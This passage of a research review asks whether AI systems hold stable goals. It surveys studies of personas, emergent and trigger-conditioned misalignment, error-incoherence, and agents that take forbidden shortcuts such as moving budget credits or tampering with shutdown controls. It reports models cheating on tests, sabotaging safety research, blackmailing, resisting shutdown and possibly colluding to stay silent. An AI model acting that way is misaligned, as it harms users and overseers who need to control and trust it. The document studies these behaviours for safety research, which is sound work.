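Carlsmith's argument requires an objective that governs what a system does when it could gain power. The best evidence for such an objective would be a preference that holds across contexts and also affects behaviour. Each property can occur without the other. The preference rankings that Zhou and Ackerman measured predicted further choices of the same kind very well but had no detectable effect on the models' work. The self-interest in the games of Abels and colleagues did affect behaviour but was not detected in the one-off tests.

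To test the first property, researchers have to measure a preference separately in contexts that differ in task, instructions, tools and assigned character, and report any reversals instead of averaging over them. To test the second, they have to let the model give up something, such as part of its budget or score, to get what it prefers. Exposing the factory AI's aims would take a test that combines the two, in which the AI gives up something in one context to affect another. None of these five studies included such a test.

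A model that reverses its choice, sharing money in a questionnaire but keeping it in a game, could still have consistent preferences. Like the factory AI, it could be following a single rule, in this case about when to compete. But that rule would be as uninformative as Shah's utility function unless it predicted the model's choices in untested contexts.

The danger from a single long-running system requires only the second property. Thousands of copies would work towards the same end only if their preferences had both properties and they wanted the same outcome. Many outcomes in *Utility Engineering* begin with "You receive", and two copies that each want to receive the same car are rivals.

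## Whether values change with the persona

In most of those experiments, models answered questions in their default role. A language model can also speak as a pirate or a demon if instructed to, and such characters would presumably want different things from the default one. If a model's values belong to the character it is playing, a new role could replace them, though a character it plays nearly everywhere might still supply the stable goals that the risk arguments require.

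### One character among many

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an account of where a model's usual character comes from. Much of the text a model learns to predict consists of people and fictional characters speaking or acting, so the model learns to simulate many of them. In one of the paper's examples, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to represent what each of them wants. Post-training then selects one character, the Assistant, and refines its traits, and the model writes that character's lines when people talk to an AI product.

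On this account, training a model to give a certain answer makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. Statements about a character can have a similar effect. Researchers trained one model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin replies in German, but gave it no examples of German replies. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German.

Marks and colleagues also point to behaviour that developers had no reason to train. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about hiding its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips. Claude's training probably never rewarded that goal, but dangerous AIs in stories often have it.

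The idea of a character can fit a lot of behaviour after the fact, though. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its reasoning that it does, answered that it doesn't, and then corrected itself. Few people would do that. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to play a consistent character and failed, like an actor given contradictory stage directions. That may be right, but the account is hard to refute if unhumanlike behaviour can be explained as a failed attempt to play a character.

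### Whether anything else has goals

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether understanding the Assistant is enough to predict what an AI will do. They describe several views about what, besides the Assistant, might have goals.

| View | What has goals besides the Assistant | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Nothing: the model only runs the simulation | Understanding the Assistant is enough |
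| Router | A simple mechanism that picks which persona to use | The system pursues something that no persona wants |
| Actor | Another humanlike persona, which plays the Assistant | The actor distorts the part for its own ends |
| Narrative | The story in which the Assistant appears | A helpful Assistant turns bad because the plot calls for it |
| Shoggoth (a fictional monster) | The model itself, whose goals may be alien | The model drops the Assistant altogether |

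The router, which switches the model between personas, is the least familiar of these. Suppose developers train a model to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a liar, or it could learn to switch, whenever the Olympics come up, to a persona whose knowledge ends in 2020. In the second case no persona would be lying, but the system as a whole would still deceive its users. A motive such as reward-seeking could also drive this switching, and so unify behaviour across personas.

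One experiment tested whether the Assistant's preferences affect text outside the Assistant's turns. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the user's side of a conversation in which the user was flipping a coin to choose a task. Heads meant a probability problem, and tails meant a plan to poison a city's water supply. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, some with the tasks swapped, it favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred. Before post-training, the same model gave both outcomes about equal probability.

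This counts against the idea that a post-trained model is still a neutral predictor. It doesn't show whether the model itself shares the Assistant's tastes, has learned to write stories that turn out as the Assistant would like, or lets the Assistant's traits carry over into its other characters. Other evidence counts against a strong version of the shoggoth view. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats as plain text, outside the usual chat format, it continued the request as part of a computer file. We might expect a model with its own agenda to show some sign of it there.

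### How firmly the Assistant stays in place

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the default persona inside three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and to answer 240 questions in each. For each role, they averaged the model's activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) over its answers, which gave the role a position in a space with thousands of dimensions.

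In a principal component analysis, 4 to 19 dimensions captured 70% of the variation between roles. In all three models, the dimension that captured the most variation ran from fantastical characters to roles such as reviewer and consultant, and the default Assistant was close to the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the direction from the average role to the default Assistant. When they pushed models without post-training along this axis, the models more often described themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. Post-training therefore seems to have built the Assistant largely from characters the models could already play.

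Lu and colleagues tested whether models keep the Assistant persona by having other AI models act as users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed in the Assistant's usual range when they helped with coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI.

What the user asks for in each message seems to explain this. The user's latest message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept the model in its usual role, while painful confidences and demands to know what being an AI feels like moved it away from that role. A coding conversation may be stable because the user needs an assistant in nearly every message, whereas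 a distressed user is looking for a confidant. If so, the persona has little stability of its own and persists because the user's messages keep eliciting it.

For these models, a change of role changes what they are willing to do as well as how they talk. Prompts that assigned a suitable villain's role got harmful answers 65–89% of the time, compared with 0.5–4.5% for the questions alone. The further a role took a model from the Assistant on the axis, the more often it answered a harmful question on the next turn (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). Distance doesn't fully determine values, though, since an angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant but the demon gives more harmful answers.

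Lu and colleagues could also hold a model in place by adjusting its activations h as it wrote:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's current position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. For example, if v has length 1, the position is −2 and τ is 1, the rule adds 3v to h, which raises the position to 1. The rule doesn't change positions already above τ. In Qwen and Llama, the rule cut harmful answers to the role-playing prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability.

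### Coding sessions that last for hours

Real coding agents work for much longer than 15 turns. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions from people who use such agents, and tested 23 models on one that ran to 9,643 steps. At 12 points they copied the session, asked an unrelated question in the copy, and discarded the copy so that the question couldn't affect the rest of the session. They also asked the question after meaningless filler of the same length. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like the trained assistant. A model's drift was its average score after the filler minus its average score after the real session. On five questions about coding, 17 of the 23 models drifted by at least 0.3.

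Most of this seems to be a change in how the model talks. When asked for its favourite programming language, a model that had read filler answered that it had no preferences, while the same model after the coding session chose Python. The judge scored that as complete drift, but the model had gone from disclaiming a preference to stating one, not from one preference to another. Answers to direct questions about identity hardly changed. Ding and colleagues say they measure "behavioral register, not latent persona".

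Even the size of the effect is uncertain. Five judge models scored answers from across the collection, and their scores differed on whether the average drift was positive or negative, although a simple count of features such as hedging phrases also showed a shift. The 23 models were also reading a session that Claude had produced, not one of their own. Newer models vary widely. In an extension from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 and GPT-6 hardly drifted at all.

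Like the changes Lu and colleagues found, this drift did not build up gradually. It was present at the earliest points measured, and sessions with their contents shuffled produced a similar shift. Researchers could test whether values change too by giving the copied agent a choice with consequences, such as whether to report a failed test or hide it.

### What an evil persona prefers

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) measured preferences directly by having Gemma-3-27B choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks. They fitted utilities to its choices, as Mazeika and colleagues had done, and repeated the procedure under prompts that gave the model other personas. The utilities of an evil persona had a correlation of −0.15 with the Assistant's, so knowing one ranking would hardly help anyone predict the other, although the evil persona's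 ranking was not simply the reverse of the Assistant's.

Gilg and colleagues then looked for the source of these choices inside the model. They trained a probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations, to predict how much the Assistant liked each task. Although they had trained it only on the Assistant, the probe also predicted the evil persona's utilities to some extent (a correlation of 0.24). It scored harmful tasks lower than harmless ones when the Assistant was active and higher when the evil persona was. They could raise the chance that a persona chose one task over another from about 5% to about 95% by adding the probe's direction to the activations for that task and subtracting it from those for the other.

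The personas in this model seem to share a way of marking options as good but disagree about which options are good, much as two shoppers can use the same five-star scale and give opposite ratings. If a single agent were behind all the personas, some preference of its own might appear in each of them, but Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of such a preference.

Personas may be more separate in larger models. In Qwen-3.5-122B, the same intervention did not control choices, and probes did not transfer between the Assistant and a version of the model trained to be sadistic.

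### Bad conduct that spreads

A prompt replaces the Assistant for one conversation, while training can change the Assistant itself, and the changes can reach far beyond the subject of the training. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025 when they trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

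Cheating can spread to other misconduct in the same way. MacDiarmid and colleagues, at Anthropic, found in 2025 that models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research and to reason about harmful goals. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, replicated the basic result with Llama 3.3 70B. They trained the model with reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. Only the runs that learned to cheat became more misaligned on tests that offered the model chances to blackmail someone or frame a colleague. When the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the misconduct did not spread.

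This is hard to explain if the model is a collection of isolated skills. Writing insecure code requires the same skill whatever the reason for it, yet *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that most of the broad misconduct disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course. The new context changed what the code implied about the character writing it. Someone who secretly sabotages a customer's program is more likely than most people to give harmful medical advice, while someone who writes faulty code for a class is not. Training on insecure code also couldn't have taught the model harmful answers on so many other subjects, so the model must already have been able to produce them.

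Studies of models' internals support this explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a small set of directions in a model's activations that four unrelated kinds of harmful training share and that exist before any of it. Removing these directions throughout training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the untrained model raised it to as much as 45.4%. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that harmful training in four open models strengthens features connected with deception and sarcasm and weakens features connected with being an assistant. Training on harmful human-written documents did not reliably have this effect, but training on the same content rewritten as questions and answers did. This fits the persona account, because answers are evidence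 about the Assistant, whereas the documents are evidence only about the people who wrote them.

Emergent misalignment is therefore good evidence that some values are not tied to the contexts in which a model learned them. It is weaker evidence that the model has a goal, because a model could be nasty in every conversation without pursuing anything from one to the next. For example, praising Nazis and giving bad medical advice are both things a villain might do, but they don't serve a common plan.

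### Characters behind triggers

A model can learn bad conduct that appears only in some contexts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a set of general questions. When the questions mentioned the sea, some of its answers were misaligned in ways that went well beyond bad recipes. This happened in 4.3% of answers to a user who wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry, and in 8.7% of answers to a user who was bored on a fishing trip.

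Training GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations had a similar result. When nothing in the prompt resembled the code, the model gave misaligned answers at most 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of its training examples were insecure code. When the prompt told it to format its answers as code, the rate was 25%. Further training on 10,000 harmless examples did not remove the problem. Dubiński and colleagues conclude that models can learn "conditional personas", which appear only when something in the prompt resembles the bad examples.

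A conditional persona is hard to find by testing. Suppose one conversation in 500 mentions the sea, and the bad persona appears in 5% of those, or one conversation in 10,000 overall. An evaluator who reads 1,000 ordinary conversations has less than a 10% chance of seeing it, but a product with 100 million conversations a day will produce about 10,000 cases in that time.

The misaligned character also does not always describe itself as misaligned. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained copies of Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad conduct and asked each copy whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI. Copies trained to give bad advice on finance, medicine or extreme sports chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Copies trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal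 advice always chose the aligned one, although in ten attempts at each question they gave at least one harmful answer to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions respectively. This mismatch shows that a model's description of its own values can be badly wrong, but it doesn't show that those copies had two characters, because a single character can misdescribe itself.

Jose and Stastny found another gap between professed and actual values. Before teaching a model to cheat, they trained it on about 56,000 documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model endorsed this view and defended it when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents.

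### Where one agent ends

Whether values are stable also depends on what we take to hold them. In *The Pando Problem*, Jan Kulveit compares AI systems to Pando, a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that grow from one root system. Each trunk can be cut down without the others falling, yet the grove is arguably one organism. With an AI, the individual might be a single conversation, the weights used in every conversation, a family of successive models, or a character. Developers could probably move a character to different weights by training another model to imitate it.

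Philosophers have mostly identified the individual AI with something close to the conversation. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, identifies the AI that people talk to with a thread of conversation and its memory, rather than with the abstract model or the hardware. If a company switches to another model halfway through, the thread continues. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, think the conversation hosts a new mind after the switch, because a model's internal state can carry plans that the text doesn't show. When Claude had to rhyme with "grab it", it chose "rabbit" before starting the line, and its internal state carried that plan forward word by word. A new model would receive the words written so far but not the plan. Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously the idea that the individual is a persona, because a persona's values can be more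 consistent than those of the weights or of a conversation in which the model changes character.

Arguments about risk depend on which of these things has goals that persist and guide behaviour. An adversary confined to one conversation ends with it, whereas a persona with harmful goals could appear in millions of conversations at once. Kulveit warns that people who think of AIs as human individuals may expect too much consistency from one system and too little coordination between several.

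Such coordination might not require communication. Suppose a company has two copies of a model check each other's work, and each is deciding whether to report the other's misconduct. If each expects the other to reason exactly as it does, it may treat its own choice as evidence of what the other will choose. Both might then stay silent. They would need similar dispositions and a reason to protect themselves, but no shared memory.

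A copy's view of what it is may affect what it tries to protect. Douglas and colleagues explored the safety implications of such self-conceptions in 2026, and *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on them. Researchers trained versions of a model to identify with different things, using text that contained no preferences, intentions or actions. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each version protected the thing it identified with than the original model did.

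| The model identifies with | Refused an operation that would end it | Ranked it first | Chose to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its weights | +45 | +74 | +54 |
| One running instance | +52 | +45 | +32 |
| Its model family | +27 | +55 | +71 |
| Its goal | +8 | +46 | +11 |
| Its preferences | +24 | +4 | +26 |

For the running instance and the family, the last column uses the nearest available substitute, because the model could not choose to keep either. In 14 of 20 comparisons, the versions objected less than the original model did to operations on things they did not identify with, so they did not become more resistant to change in general.

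If this result holds for frontier models, developers have some influence over whether copies share an interest in survival. Copies that identify with the weights all have the same thing to protect, whereas copies that each identify with their own running instance have different things to protect and might compete for computing time.

### Many characters, one usually in charge

The evidence that a model's values vary between personas is compatible with the evidence that a single persona can make it a coherent agent. The same weights can produce characters with very different preferences, but one of them, the Assistant, handles most tasks. Carlsmith's argument depends on which character is active when the model has a chance to gain power. An AI is most likely to be able to gain access, copy files or spend money while it is coding or carrying out office tasks. In the conversations that Lu and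 colleagues studied, models stayed in the Assistant persona when given requests of that kind. They drifted mostly where they could do little except talk, which can still be dangerous for a vulnerable user. The variety of personas is therefore only mildly reassuring about power-seeking, because if the usual Assistant had a harmful trait, most working copies would have it too.

However, a shared character need not mean a shared goal, since copies of a conscientious Assistant may work for rivals. To act as a single adversary, the copies would need to share a goal that doesn't depend on whom they work for. Marks and colleagues give a plausible example. If a model learned to portray the Assistant as a mistreated worker, it might also portray the Assistant as resentful towards its developer or humanity, and that resentment could give many copies a common goal. None of these experiments shows a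 deployed model with such a motive.

Having values that change with the persona is also dangerous, because ordinary tests may never reveal a persona that appears only after an unusual cue. A consistent persona is easier to examine and correct, so coherence is an advantage if its values are good.

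## Whether errors are consistent when a task is repeated

A model can answer the same question differently on different attempts, even with the same persona and instructions. These differences may be a clue to its goals. A system that reliably pursued the wrong outcome would presumably make much the same error every time, whereas a confused system might make a different one on each attempt.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *The Hot Mess of AI* to predict how more capable AI will fail. They expect erratic behaviour to cause occasional industrial accidents and consider consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal less likely.

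The idea goes back to a small survey that Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, described in a 2023 post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. Colleagues with backgrounds in neuroscience and machine learning listed 60 organisms, people, organisations and AI models. Some then ranked them by intelligence and others by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, those ranked more intelligent tended to be ranked less coherent. But the people judging coherence often disagreed, and Sohl-Dickstein points out that smarter creatures may only seem less coherent because we understand fewer of their actions. The survey question also treated having one fixed goal and not undermining oneself as a single trait, though someone with many goals may pursue all of them efficiently. A reader of the post objected that a powerful agent can harm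 a weaker one without being the more coherent of the two.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Statisticians divide the expected squared error of a prediction into two parts (leaving aside any noise in the correct answers):

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the gap between the average prediction and the correct answer, and variance measures how far individual predictions scatter around their average. Statisticians usually study variance by training a model several times, but Hägele and colleagues run one trained model repeatedly on the same task. Error-incoherence is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if every error is systematic and 1 if the errors average out completely.

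Suppose a coding agent's work passes a test on 12 of 30 runs. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 0.4 and the target is 1. The squared bias is (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36, the variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the error is their sum, 0.60. Error-incoherence is the variance's share of the error, 0.24/0.60 = 40%, which equals the pass rate. This holds for any pass rate p, because the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p). Over many equally weighted tests, error-incoherence is the probability that a randomly chosen failure would become a pass if the agent ran the task again.

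Hägele and colleagues applied the measure to four kinds of task.

| Task | What the models did | Target |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MMLU | Answered multiple-choice questions on graduate-level science and on general knowledge | The correct option |
| SWE-bench | Fixed reported problems in real software, using tools | Passing every unit test |
| Safety questions | Said how they would respond to, for example, being disconnected or having their training objective changed | The answer labelled as aligned |
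| Synthetic optimiser | Imitated a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical surface | The lowest point |

The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family, all current in the summer of 2025. For the synthetic task, the researchers trained small networks. They collected at least 30 attempts at each question. On GPQA and MMLU, they used ten different sets of example questions in the prompt, with three attempts per set, so the context also varied slightly. For the multiple-choice benchmarks, they used a version of the split based on log probabilities and found similar patterns with squared errors. They also let the frontier models assign a probability to each option, so that an unsure model could give the same probabilities on every attempt.

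### Longer reasoning and more scattered errors

The clearest result, from Hägele and colleagues, is that error-incoherence was higher on questions where a model reasoned longer or took more actions. This held on GPQA, SWE-bench and the safety questions they reported, but they left out the sets of multiple-choice safety questions that showed no noticeable trend. For open-ended safety questions, they could measure only how much the answers varied, because there was no single correct text from which to measure bias.

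A rise in variance's share of the error with task length is informative, although one commenter called it trivial because harder tasks cause more mistakes and mistakes are a kind of variance. More mistakes do not automatically raise that share, which is called error-incoherence. On a single coding test, a lower pass rate means lower error-incoherence. For it to rise with length, failures on long tasks must more often be ones that another attempt would have avoided.

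Models also tend to reason longer on harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median reasoning length. The two halves were almost equally accurate, but the longer half had much higher error-incoherence.

This comparison could still reflect the questions rather than the models. For many questions, a short argument may be able to support only one answer, while a long argument could plausibly lead to several. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers, whoever was reasoning. The experiment can't distinguish this from a tendency of language models to become less consistent as they reason for longer.

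Longer reasoning probably does not by itself make errors more incoherent. When the researchers used a setting that makes models reason for longer, accuracy on GPQA improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. When a model spontaneously reasons for much longer than usual, the length may be a sign that it is already having difficulty.

Averaging several attempts reduces error-incoherence too. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Averaging E answers divides the variance by E and doesn't change the bias. If squared bias and variance are both 0.2, error-incoherence is 50%. Averaging four answers lowers the variance to 0.05 and error-incoherence to 0.05/0.25 = 20%. An agent can't average actions it can't undo, but Hägele and colleagues expect other kinds of error correction to help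 as well.

### Whether larger models are less consistent

The results for model size are mixed. In the Qwen3 family, error-incoherence fell with size on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions it stayed flat or rose, but the trend was noisy. Larger models were more accurate on both, so a rise means only that bias shrank faster than variance. In Gemma 3, error-incoherence rose slightly on the hardest of five groups of questions and fell on the other four. In Llama 3, it did not rise even on the hardest MMLU questions.

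In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM accuses the paper of selective emphasis because its abstract stresses the settings in which larger models were more incoherent. A reply on the paper's behalf says that the conclusion depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that two of the three settings in the main comparison show a clear positive relationship. Those two settings, the survey and the synthetic optimiser, tell us least about language models doing real work.

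The synthetic networks had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters. As they grew, bias fell much faster than variance, and Hägele and colleagues infer that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably. RobertM objects that the small networks had high bias because they could not follow the path, not because they had a different objective.

Another problem is that these networks never repeated a task. They always output the most probable next symbol, so the same starting point always led to the same path, and the variance must have come from differences between the 4,096 starting points. Suppose a network always stopped a little short of the lowest point, whichever side it came from. Its final positions would average close to that point, so nearly all its error would count as variance, even though it made the same mistake every time.

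Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, also dispute the trend with size, reporting that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend on the Hot Mess paper's own data. The coding example shows how measures can give opposite results. If a larger model passes a test 90% of the time and a smaller one 50%, two runs of the larger model get the same result 82% of the time, compared with 50% for the smaller. The larger model is more consistent by that standard, but its error-incoherence is higher, at 90% compared with 50%.

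### A share of error is not an amount of error

RobertM's main criticism is that error-incoherence ignores the size of the error. Suppose a model has a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Over 99.9% of its error is variance, so it counts as almost entirely incoherent even though it rarely makes mistakes. Another commenter adds that playing some games well requires random choices, such as whether to bluff in poker, and that a measure of this kind would count those choices as noise.

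The reply in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* is that the nearly perfect model would still be in a much better position than one with consistent errors. If the nearly perfect model ever pursued a goal nobody had trained into it, its copies would pursue different goals, and none would keep to one for long. The reply also denies that the paper assumes away deceptive systems. A deceptive system consistently brings about an outcome its developers don't want, so its failures would appear as bias.

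Consistent harmful errors would appear as bias only if the tests included the situations in which the model misbehaves, and even then they could be hard to see in an average. Suppose a model makes unsystematic mistakes on 10% of its attempts at 999 ordinary tasks, and does the same harmful thing every time on one other task. Including the harmful task lowers its error-incoherence only from 90% to 89%. Carlsmith's argument is about this sort of behaviour, since a model could gain power in only a few circumstances.

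The Hot Mess team has conceded part of the criticism. In one reply, they accept that "coherence" has misleading connotations and offer "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. They say the study did not measure how many errors a model makes or whether the errors within a single attempt resemble one another. They also agree that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence.

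The revised version of *The Hot Mess of AI* mostly uses the term "error-incoherence", while the abstract on the website of ICLR, the conference that accepted the paper, uses "incoherence". Hägele and colleagues changed the accompanying blog post more. In it, they now describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, and single out the result about long tasks as their most robust finding. They replaced a heading stating that scale doesn't imply "supercoherence" with the narrower claim that it doesn't imply more coherent errors. They also added a paragraph on limitations, explaining that the method needs well-defined targets and so can reveal little about hidden objectives.

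However, the revision keeps the main forecast. The abstract still predicts that accidents are more likely than consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal, and the conclusion still says that failures on complex tasks are unlikely to correspond to any stable goal. The new name describes the measurement accurately, but the forecast depends on the broader meaning of the old name.

### Repeated questions and repeated jobs in newer models

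Answers can also vary harmlessly, because a question is ambiguous or the model has no preference between the answers. To exclude these cases, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions that either have high stakes or have a clear answer, such as whether someone who feels fine after four beers can drive home. They asked a model each question 20 times, and a judge model sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. If a fraction pₖ of the answers take position k, the effective number of positions is e^H, where H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ. This number is 1 if all the answers agree and 2 if they divide evenly between two positions.

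Graham and colleagues found that sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic held about 1.06 positions per question on average. Depending on the model, 71% to 94% of the questions got the same position all 20 times. These findings are compatible with the Hot Mess results because Graham and colleagues counted contradictions among all answers to clear questions, while Hägele and colleagues measured the composition of errors, many of which were on hard questions. Graham and colleagues also warn that their idea of a clear answer largely matches what developers train models to say.

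Models with narrow training in bad conduct did much worse. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code held about 2.4 positions per question, and when asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities. Another version, trained on harmless facts that together fit Adolf Hitler's biography, was as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was. This complicates the persona account of emergent misalignment. Narrow training can spread bad conduct widely without producing one villain with settled views. (The insecure-code model also scored 16 percentage points lower in school arithmetic, so some of its contradictions may come from general damage.)

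Agents are less consistent on longer jobs. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks and found that results varied between runs on 18% of them for GPT-Sol, the steadiest model, and on 46% for Sonnet. On a larger set of 87 tasks, Sonnet passed 24 at least once in five runs but only 12 in all five.

The same figures imply that most of Sonnet's failures came from tasks it failed on every run. It passed 19.3% of all runs, or about 84 of 435. The 12 reliable tasks account for 60 of those passes, so the 12 unreliable tasks produced about 24 passes and 36 failures. The other 63 tasks produced 315 failures, roughly nine-tenths of the total. If we count only passes and failures, the error is mostly bias. But these figures don't distinguish a task that Sonnet failed in five different ways from one it failed five times in the same way. SWE-bench has the same problem, because code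 that fails a test for a new reason on every run still counts as pure bias.

### From inconsistent errors to goals

Bias on these tasks therefore needn't come from a wrong goal. A model may fail a coding task every time because the task is too hard for it. Variance is also poor evidence that a goal is missing, since a student who badly wants to pass an exam may give a different guess each time they face a question that is too hard.

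Yudkowsky and others expect a system's general skill at achieving things to develop before, or extend further than, its attachment to the intended goal. A commenter on RobertM's post argues that such a system would know how to get what it wanted but would want the wrong thing, so its failures should be consistent. If failures instead become more scattered as models improve, that counts slightly against the theory. Even this commenter, who defends the paper, thinks a well-calibrated summary would describe the evidence as extremely weak. The trend with size is too uncertain to make the evidence much stronger, and nobody had much reason to suspect that wrong answers in a science quiz served a hidden goal.

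Failures on long tasks can also have several causes. An agent may lose track of something it read hours earlier, such as an instruction not to touch a database. It may never look for information it could have got by asking one question. Or it may have all the relevant information and still choose badly because its values are wrong for that situation. Any of these could happen on every run or only on some, so error-incoherence doesn't distinguish them. Researchers could do so by repeating the instruction just before the decision and giving the agent an easy way to ask questions. Failures that persisted after both changes would be better evidence of bad values than any degree of inconsistency between runs.

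*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) traces unreliable results to randomness during execution, ambiguous task descriptions and variation in the agent's own behaviour. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures the consistency of outcomes separately from the consistency of the steps that lead to them. An agent with a stable goal could take different steps on every run as it adapted to obstacles, so the sign of such a goal would be consistent outcomes.

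Hägele and colleagues allow for such a goal. They divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what the developers intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, but worry that it would come to dominate where developers specify the objective poorly, because variance and the first part should both shrink as models improve. A model that has learned to please its grader, as o3 increasingly did during training, could make fewer and fewer random mistakes while consistently doing something its developers didn't want.

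The study therefore gives reason to doubt that greater scale alone will turn a model's mistakes into the pursuit of a single wrong goal. It provides almost no evidence against Carlsmith's premise about power-seeking, because its tasks offered the models little or no power to gain. A more relevant study would examine what a model's failures have in common across different jobs. If an agent's mistakes in coding, purchasing and hiring kept leaving it with more access than the work required, they would suggest a shared aim, even if the mistakes were otherwise different.

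## Whether AI agents seek power or protect themselves in tests

Some researchers test directly for the behaviour the instrumental convergence thesis predicts, such as taking extra resources or resisting shutdown. They usually give an agent a task in a simulated setting and record whether it breaks a rule to get something useful. Most agents rarely do, but the rate depends heavily on the model and the situation.

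### Forbidden shortcuts at work

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven office tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a cloud service will slow down unless the agent deals with a budget shortfall. The agent can scale services back and request an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the agent has to finish some analyses before its virtual machine shuts down, and can either ask for more time or tamper with the shutdown controls. These two shortcuts are close to the standard examples of resource acquisition and self-preservation. Others, such as overriding the maintenance controls on a software release, are only loosely related to them.

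The prompt never mentions the shortcut, so the agent has to discover it in the files and tools. Afterwards, a program checks the state of the simulated computer, for instance whether any credits moved. The score therefore doesn't depend on the agent's account of what it did or on another model's opinion. (The researchers added two cases to the program's 84 after reading the logs.)

Each model did eight versions of every task three times, making 1,680 runs. Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). Gemini 3 Flash took it in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, and together they accounted for 66.3% of the cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Three tasks (the budget, the software release and the virtual machine) accounted for 84.9% of the cases.

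The table shows the number of cases in each version, worked out from the rates that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report.

| Version of the task | Cases in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Baseline, with monitoring | 6 |
| Baseline, with success described as critical | 4 |
| Baseline, with critical success and existential stakes | 3 |
| Vague rule about the shortcut | 14 |
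| Shortcut permitted | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless for the task | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

Blocking the official route had by far the largest effect, raising the rate from 1.9% to 17.6%. Telling the agent that success was critical made no difference. This is not very surprising, because agents completed 98.9% of tasks when the official route was open, so they had little to gain from cheating, however important the task was.

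The overall rate of 5.1% combines different situations. In 18 of the 86 cases, the rules permitted the shortcut. Where the rules clearly forbade the shortcut and the official route was open, agents took the shortcut in 17 of 840 runs, or 2%.

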